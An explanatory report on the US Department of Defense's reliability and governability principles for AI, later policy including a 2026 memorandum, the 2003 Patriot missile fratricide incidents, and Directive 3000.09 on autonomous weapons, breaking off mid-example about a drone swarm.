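# Reliability and governability in military and intelligence AI

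## What the two principles require and where they come from

Reliability and governability are two of the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted for artificial intelligence in February 2020. The other three require that people remain responsible for what AI systems do, that the department take steps against unintended bias, and that the relevant staff understand how the systems work. All five apply to non-combat uses, such as predicting when a helicopter engine will need repair, as well as to combat uses, such as picking out targets. The department, nicknamed the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

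Armed forces had tested their equipment long before anyone worried about AI. A separate list of principles for AI seemed necessary because many AI systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer, so an engineer can't read the code and work out what the system will do in an untested situation. Reliability concerns whether the system will do its job, and governability concerns what people can do when it does something else.

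Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted the list on February 24, 2020, as the Associated Press reported that day in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). He adapted it from the list of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The board had consulted experts and the public for 15 months.

### "Reliable", clause by clause

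*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording the Department of Defense adopted. Under the "reliable" principle, the department promises that its AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and that its safety, security and effectiveness "will be subject to testing and assurance" within those uses and across its whole life cycle.

The defined use comes first because nobody can test whether a system works until someone has written down what it is for. Software that finds ships in satellite pictures may do well with one camera over open water and badly with another over a crowded harbour, so it can be called reliable only for a specified camera and type of water. A unit that takes the software to a new coast has left the defined use, and the promise of reliability no longer applies.

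Tests produce measurements, while assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence such as those measurements, that the system will behave as required in its intended use. The adopted text does not specify how much confidence is enough, and it contains no error rate or minimum number of trials. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* ties the amount of assurance to the stakes: perhaps none where no life, well-being or property is at risk, and a great deal where lives are. That is sensible, but it leaves whoever runs the programme with the hard part, which is deciding how much assurance a particular system needs.

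The life-cycle clause matters more for AI than for most equipment. Engineers can freeze a model before fielding it or let it keep learning from new data. A model that keeps learning may no longer be the one testers approved, and the Defense Innovation Board concluded that checks on such systems would have to run during operation. Freezing a model only partly avoids this problem, because updating it with fresh data in effect creates a new model. The Board also worried about stacks of AI systems in which each part passes its own test. It conceded that adequately testing the whole stack "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many possible situations to try or simulate.

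The Pentagon divides testing into two main kinds. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system, and shows whether it meets its specification (verification). In operational testing, the units that will use the system try it in conditions as realistic as testers can arrange, which shows whether it meets the need that led the military to buy it (validation). A system can pass the first and fail the second, for instance because its specification did not account for dust. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers and buyers would judge its operational tests. The director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the secretary and to Congress. By law, a major weapon programme must complete initial operational testing before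 full-rate production. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor that assessed AI testing for the Defense Innovation Board, found that AI blurs the line between the two kinds of testing, because testers have to follow the software from the collection of its data through to its upkeep in the field.

### "Governable", clause by clause

Under its "governable" principle, the Department of Defense promises to design AI to fulfil its intended functions while keeping the ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

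Nobody can detect an unintended consequence unless someone has settled what was intended, so this clause depends on the defined uses in the other principle. The wording leaves open whether the system itself must do the detecting or whether a watchful operator is enough. For risky uses at least, the Defense Innovation Board meant that the system should be able to recognise when it has strayed outside its intended domain, and should then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt. This requirement is hard to meet. For example, an image classifier trained only on trucks and tanks will often label a tractor as one or the other with high confidence, and nothing in its output shows that the tractor fits neither category.

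The department did not define "disengage" or "deactivate" in its announcement. In ordinary usage, disengaging an AI means taking it off the task while the rest of the machine keeps running, as when a pilot takes back the controls from an autopilot. Deactivating it means switching it off. Both abilities apply only to systems that show *unintended* behaviour. If a government signs a ceasefire while an armed drone is patrolling as designed, the drone's behaviour is still intended. A sensible designer would provide a way to recall it, but the principle, as worded, does not require one.

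The principle also does not require an off switch that works at every moment. The Defense Innovation Board considered asking the Pentagon to build AI systems that people can always disable completely, and explained in a footnote why it did not. The Pentagon already used weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. The Board added that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable", and offered its wording as a compromise between the two concerns. The comparison with older weapons may be fair but incomplete. An AI-guided weapon may be out of reach for an hour and keep making choices throughout, while a shell in flight is beyond recall for only seconds and cannot choose a new target.

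A system can have either property without the other. Two hypothetical driverless supply trucks illustrate this. The first has completed ten thousand trial runs along a desert road without a fault, but it has no radio or stop button, so nobody can stop it when it turns off towards a village one day. It is reliable but not governable. The second gets lost on every third run, but an onboard monitor detects when it leaves the route, and a soldier in the vehicle behind can stop it at once. It is governable but too unreliable to be trusted with delivering water.

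### What the Pentagon changed in the Board's draft

Esper's versions of these two principles differ from the Board's October 2019 proposal by only a few words, but one of the differences is substantial. The trade press treated his list as a straight adoption, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called it "just about identical" to the proposal.

| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Department of Defense, 2020 |
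|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | an explicit "domain of use" | explicit "uses" |
| What testers examine | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness |
| What the system must avoid | unintended harm or disruption | unintended consequences |
| Who or what stops it | "human or automated" | not stated |
| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | unintended behaviour |
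| Form of the commitment | "should" | "will" |

The change to the fourth row may reverse an earlier one. According to Asymmetric Dialogue's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?*, a blog's repost of a news story from the time, the Board amended the governable principle at the last minute to stress that humans need a way to deactivate a misbehaving system. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) appears to preserve the wording from before that amendment, which says "disengage or deactivate" and doesn't mention humans. If so, Esper's department returned to something close to the earlier version and dropped the words the Board had added.

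The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* called for "human or automated" shutdown, so a system that only a computer could shut down would have satisfied it as well as one that only a person could. The Pentagon therefore didn't remove a requirement for human control when it cut those words. It also cut "escalatory", the Board's word for behaviour that could widen a conflict, such as two sides' systems provoking each other faster than anyone can step in. The adopted text still covers unintended escalation, which is a form of unintended behaviour. Both cuts removed emphasis, which could affect what gets tested. A programme manager who reads "escalatory" will probably think to test for it, but may not if the text says only "unintended behavior".

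Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" took away more. Effectiveness is whether the system achieves its purpose in the defined use. Robustness is its ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances change, including outside the intended operating conditions. The Board had included robustness, though it weakened the idea by confining the tests to the domain of use. After February 2020, the Pentagon's principles no longer mentioned robustness, the property a thinking enemy is most likely to attack.

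### The versions of NATO and the intelligence agencies

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use include both reliability and governability. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, the allies adopted the principles in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The reliability principle closely follows the American one, with explicit use cases and with testing and assurance over the life cycle, but it replaces "effectiveness" with "robustness" and adds NATO or national certification procedures. The governability principle keeps the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps that people might take, and adds a call for appropriate human-machine interaction, restoring part of what Esper's department had cut.

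The US Intelligence Community, the group of agencies under the Director of National Intelligence, published its own Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics in July 2020. These include reliability but not governability. Reliability appears under the heading "secure and resilient", as one of the qualities, along with security and accuracy, that best practice should maximise. The closest principle to governability is the one on human-centred development, which concerns human judgement and does not cover switching a system off. A likely reason for the omission is that much of what these agencies want from AI is sorting and summarising, and an analyst who distrusts a summary can ignore it. That reasoning is weaker for an AI system that takes actions of its own on a network.

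### A proposal to borrow the engineers' words

By 2022 the Pentagon wanted standard definitions that it could write into contracts. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the Pentagon should take most of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that leads on technical standards. NIST was then drafting a framework for managing AI risks. Probasco wanted the Pentagon to keep "responsible" and "traceable", which have a particular meaning in a military chain of command. She wanted it to replace "reliable" with NIST's "reliability" and "governable" with "safe".

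She objected that the Pentagon had used "reliable" to cover three properties that engineers test in different ways, and had left out what engineers usually mean by the word, which is performance sustained over time. The international standard that NIST quoted defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". CSET gives the example of software that must recognise mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 percent of the time. If the rate slips to 98 percent over months of use, and the software mistakes some passenger buses for missile carriers, it was effective at first but never reliable.

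On this view, "governable" was redundant. The approaches to AI safety in NIST's draft already included real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its expected function. The duty to fulfil intended functions could go under accuracy. CSET also urged the Pentagon to adopt "robustness", which Probasco found missing from its guidance. The case for separate terms is strong for testing, because a tester can measure drift or try out a shutdown procedure but can't measure "governable" as a whole. The case for dropping "governable" is weaker, because to an engineer "safe" mostly means that a system doesn't cause harm. A system can also escape its operators' control without hurting anyone, and a commander would want to know about that too.

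### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump took the engineers' approach, though he used different words. On June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaced National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024. The full title of NSM-25, given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, shows that it aimed both at using AI for national security and at "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration said it ended NSM-25 because the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had left the forces dependent on single vendors.

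The new policy has four pillars. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay, and adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source technology to their needs. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. The fourth pillar, assurance, contains the successors to the two principles of 2020. It requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defined each of these terms. The assurance pillar also has a clause against vendors disabling the military's AI.

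- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

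The first two follow CSET's recommended standard almost word for word, but they omit the time interval, which was why Probasco had preferred NIST's definition. The new text also has no equivalent of the Pentagon's phrase about entire life cycles. It adds a phrase about conditions outside the intended ones. This fills the largest gap in the 2020 text, which covered only the defined uses.

No single newer principle replaces governability. Controllability covers its monitoring and off switch, while steerability and robustness both cover parts of avoiding unintended consequences. The newer principles are also broader. Corrective action "as needed" doesn't depend on the system having misbehaved, so it covers the drone in the ceasefire. It also includes milder measures than a shutdown, such as cutting a system's permissions or sending its output to a human for review. Steerability adds a concern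 that there was little reason to consider when the 2020 list was written. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, shape the models' behaviour through training and written instructions, and a buyer needs to know how reliably the models behave as intended.

The definition no longer explicitly requires an off switch. A supplier could argue that being able to retrain a model next month counts as corrective action, and it is unclear from the definition whether the supplier would be right. Steerability doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns the aims that people give a system, not their power to stop it. The owners of the first supply truck could steer it in this sense by reprogramming its route every evening, and still have no way to halt it on the road. The duty to build systems that can detect trouble themselves is also weaker, since a person watching a screen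 is enough for monitoring.

The pillar's sentence on testing also lists only one of the four defined properties, reliability. The White House ordered "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, which are largely terms from computer security. Whether agencies must test robustness, steerability and controllability, or only design for them, will depend on standard methods. The memorandum called for these within 120 days from the secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence. The memorandum also requires agencies to prioritize research on all four properties, a sign that the administration doesn't regard the engineering as finished.

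Outside readers disagreed about whether the memorandum made policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a move from governance first to speed first, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the administration paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) saw a move toward caution, citing the sentence on testing. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Klare found the memorandum cautious compared with Trump's hands-off orders of 2025, while the critics focused on what it removed from Biden's memorandum.

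### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

Trump did not mention the 2020 principles in the memorandum. He rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but that phrase probably does not cover the principles, which Esper adopted in Trump's first term, more than four years before NSM-25 existed. It much more naturally refers to the framework on governance and risk management that the Biden administration issued alongside NSM-25.

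There is also positive evidence that the principles were still in effect in 2026. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires any use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the AI Ethical Principles. An undated page from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO's *Responsible AI*, presents them as a commitment that the office is putting into practice. The department's website now labels the original announcement as part of a historical collection, but that label is a warning about old web pages and doesn't revoke the principles.

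So the principles are most probably still in force as policy, since no one has withdrawn them, but their standing has dropped. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use and "casts suspicion on the concept of AI responsibility". The White House has since told the secretary to revise the weapons directive, which gives the principles much of their practical force, and to bring all other relevant policies into line with the memorandum. A secretary could drop the 2020 wording without repealing it, by leaving the reference to it out of the directive's next edition.

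## The Patriot missile shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery uses a radar, a control station and missile launchers to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. Its software predated modern AI and followed rules written by engineers. Writers on military AI still discuss the Patriot because newer systems often divide the work in the same way, with a computer classifying each object and people supervising it who can overrule it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot as a case study, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among the weapons that can already select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

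### How a battery decides to fire

When the Patriot's radar detects an object, the software follows it as a "track" and labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. The label is based on the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF is a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically with the right code. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at any threat that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

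John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

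During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because shooting down a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado, March 23

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the official British inquiry, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about one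 minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

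A correct IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted code, was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The IFF had passed a ground check before the engines started. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power, it could hardly have answered in either mode.

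The crew also had no good second source of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

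### The F/A-18, April 2

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. The system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like missile trajectories. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

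The interceptor that killed a Navy F/A-18 pilot carried its own seeker for the last part of the flight. Hawley believes the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the pilot's aircraft, which happened to be nearby.

US Central Command published a less detailed and somewhat different account. It said that two batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Both accounts could be true if the ghost track came from radars that were following the jet.

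### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers separate from the Defense Innovation Board, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so Patriot was reliable at the job the Army had given it.

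Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a theatre with about 60 Patriot batteries. The panel put the number of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions, so that "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents". If there were two million such occasions, for example, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shoot-downs. (How testers measure failures that rare is a problem that returns with Project Maven's image recognition.)

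Patriot's record looks much worse when measured against the shots it fired. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). The system could have a tiny rate of confusion and still produce this result, because real missiles were so scarce and friendly aircraft so common that the few errors made up a large share of the engagements. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging reliability without the number of chances to make the error. A defined use for a weapon like Patriot has to include how many friendly aircraft will be around it, as well as the type of target.

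### Why the override did not help

The crews could have prevented both shoot-downs. Scharre reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so it could not have fired without an operator's approval. Before the second shoot-down, the tactical director could have left the launchers on standby, and operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not preventing the shoot-down. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

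The usual explanation is automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues define as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow the system when it is wrong. The crew that approved the shot at the Tornado made the second kind of error. But the word "bias" is a little harsh, because it suggests that they ignored contrary evidence, and they had very little of it. They had a minute to decide, and almost everything they knew about the track came from the software they were supposed to be checking.

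Long watches made this worse. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence, Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. They notice trouble late and need time to understand it before they can act. Over months they also lose the skill of doing the job themselves, because the machine does it for them. Simulators only partly help, because the extreme situations in which a human must step in are the hardest to train for.

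Automation tends to increase the training that operators need, but after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and shortened their training. The Army's investigators criticised its "rote drills", and the Ministry of Defence found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standards, but that training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms.

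The lack of knowledge was plainer in the F/A-18 case. Standby was in effect an off switch, and the director took the batteries out of standby because he did not know or had forgotten what they would do next. The lesson for governability is that an off switch protects people only if someone has time to use it and understands what the system is about to do. Hawley calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons now has rules on operator interfaces.

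Human control limited the damage, although it was far more useful for preventing further mistakes than for preventing the first. Scharre points out that operators quickly regained control after each shoot-down, whereas a battery that nobody could stop might have kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Friendly aircraft remained at risk between the two shoot-downs. On about March 25, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar without hurting anyone.

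### Whether automation was to blame

Some evidence suggests that these were really failures of identification and training. A working IFF unit would have saved the Tornado, and a soldier approved the shot. People also misidentify aircraft when a computer has given them the right data. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing, as Ding recounts.

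Putting a pilot in charge does not solve the problem either. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that at least one crewed fighter was suspected. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in the Middle East on December 4, 2026. On December 6 the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

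The objection applies fairly well to the Tornado but not to the F/A-18. On Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire at the F/A-18 on April 2, and better IFF would not have corrected a track that didn't correspond to a real aircraft. Even in the Tornado's case, the Army had automated identification, among other tasks. Patriot's designers had set the system to count a missing IFF reply towards classifying a target as hostile, so it treated a friendly aircraft's broken transponder as evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

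Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. That probably goes too far, given the British finding that a delay would have been enough. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited. But waiting would have put their lives at risk if the alarm was real, and the Army had taught them to assume the computer was right.

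Ding is more persuasive on what the Army already knew. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Exercises had repeatedly shown that Mode 4 IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Ding blames the Pentagon's software procurement, in which contractors built to a fixed specification and soldiers tried the result only near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. The Army then left its crews to compensate for the faults. Because the automated design depended on operators catching its errors within a minute, it makes little sense to blame training instead of automation.

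### What changed, and what it cost

The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shoot-down. Army Patriot units work under Air Force control, and the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get that permission, and in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, Patriot had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that campaign. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

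The Army also added oversight to the decisions leading up to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shoot-downs. Hawley, who knew the system better, was less satisfied a year later. Training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

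Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on approving every shot will be overwhelmed, and some missiles will get through. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system, yet it recommended more operator control because it expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew facing both would have to let the software fire quickly at some tracks while holding it back from others. Hawley's main complaint was that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing.

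## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It requires officials to check that such a weapon is reliable and governable before it enters service. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, more than seven years before the department adopted its AI principles. Paul Scharre, who later studied the Patriot shoot-downs, led the group that drafted it, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Its stated purpose was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012). An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Both Patriot shoot-downs fit this definition.

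The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dates from January 25, 2023. It reprints the AI principles that autonomous weapons must follow, and adds a flowchart and a working group to help the officials who approve them. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the text, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change".

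### Which weapons it covers

The classification depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in on the target by itself.

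Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning people can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot's automatic mode is nominally in this category.

The design and testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. They do not apply to mines, unguided munitions, manually steered munitions, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. Horowitz said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, even if it recommends targets.

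### What a weapon has to do

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore have to simulate an enemy who jams radios, sets out decoys and changes tactics after seeing the weapon in use. The weapon must also be "sufficiently robust", which the 2020 principles do not require.

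The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a programme office can't blame the crew for a failure and declare the weapon sound. Minimising failure, though, means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

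A weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This is the strongest governability rule in the directive, because it can work without anyone monitoring the weapon. An engineer might implement it with a timer, a boundary on a digital map and a default action for when the weapon reaches either limit. The rule can make a weapon less effective, since a drone whose time runs out with an enemy launcher in view has to break off or contact an operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander can still plan a long search over a large area.

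Operators need an interface that shows the system's status and makes clear which actions they must perform and which the system will. The Patriot director who brought his launchers to "ready" in April 2003 lacked that knowledge. The interface must also give clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, but this does not mean operators can switch the system off after launch.

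After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any further change requires new checks that its critical safety features have not degraded. Testers also look for new "operating states", which for a drone might include searching, tracking and attacking. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of each new state. A change in how the system moves between states, such as an update that lets a drone go straight from searching to attacking, may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that make the earlier tests out of date.

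Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon's algorithms quickly to correct bad behaviour. This conflicts with the requirement to retest the weapon after changes, because in wartime retesting a fix could take longer than programming it.

### The senior review

All these weapons go through legal review and testing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, twice. Whether a weapon needs this senior review depends on a short series of checks:

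1. A weapon needs no new review if an earlier approval covers it, or if the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
2. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it defends bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and if it targets equipment, not people.
3. An operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels is exempt on the same condition about targets.
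4. A weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for instance by jamming it, is exempt.
5. Any other autonomous weapon goes to senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
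| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the system, interface and training confirm it |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance and shown that reprogramming is fast enough |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Research, experiments and prototypes need no senior approval, a point Horowitz (2025) stressed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But "fielding" covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a combat deployment a demonstration. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

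The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials asks. A system with a waiver must still meet the rules on design and testing, but the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

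Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for defensive weapons. Horowitz defends that exemption by arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews keep them safe enough. He cites Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. Patriot supports his argument less well, because ordinary testing had found its fault and the Army left it uncorrected. It might have helped if three senior officials had asked about that test result.

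### Why no human has to be "in the loop"

The directive does not require a human "in the loop", meaning someone who approves each target, though many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the text, and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose. Even the Pentagon has encouraged the mistaken belief. In June 2026 one of its officials told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

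The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it.

Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. Its seeker then uses image recognition to look for an aircraft to attack, and nobody can overrule it. He thinks this satisfies the directive, because accountable people made the decisions to use force and to fire. All their judgement comes before the missile has found its target, so they have to judge the place, the likely targets and the missile's known error rate. Test results therefore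 matter far more than they would if a person checked each target.

He considers an autonomous tank a harder case because targets and circumstances vary so much in ground combat, and he expects it to have closer oversight and narrower missions. Nuclear weapons are the exception. A separate policy, the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

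### A swarm and a scattered tank formation

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that tests these definitions. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover.

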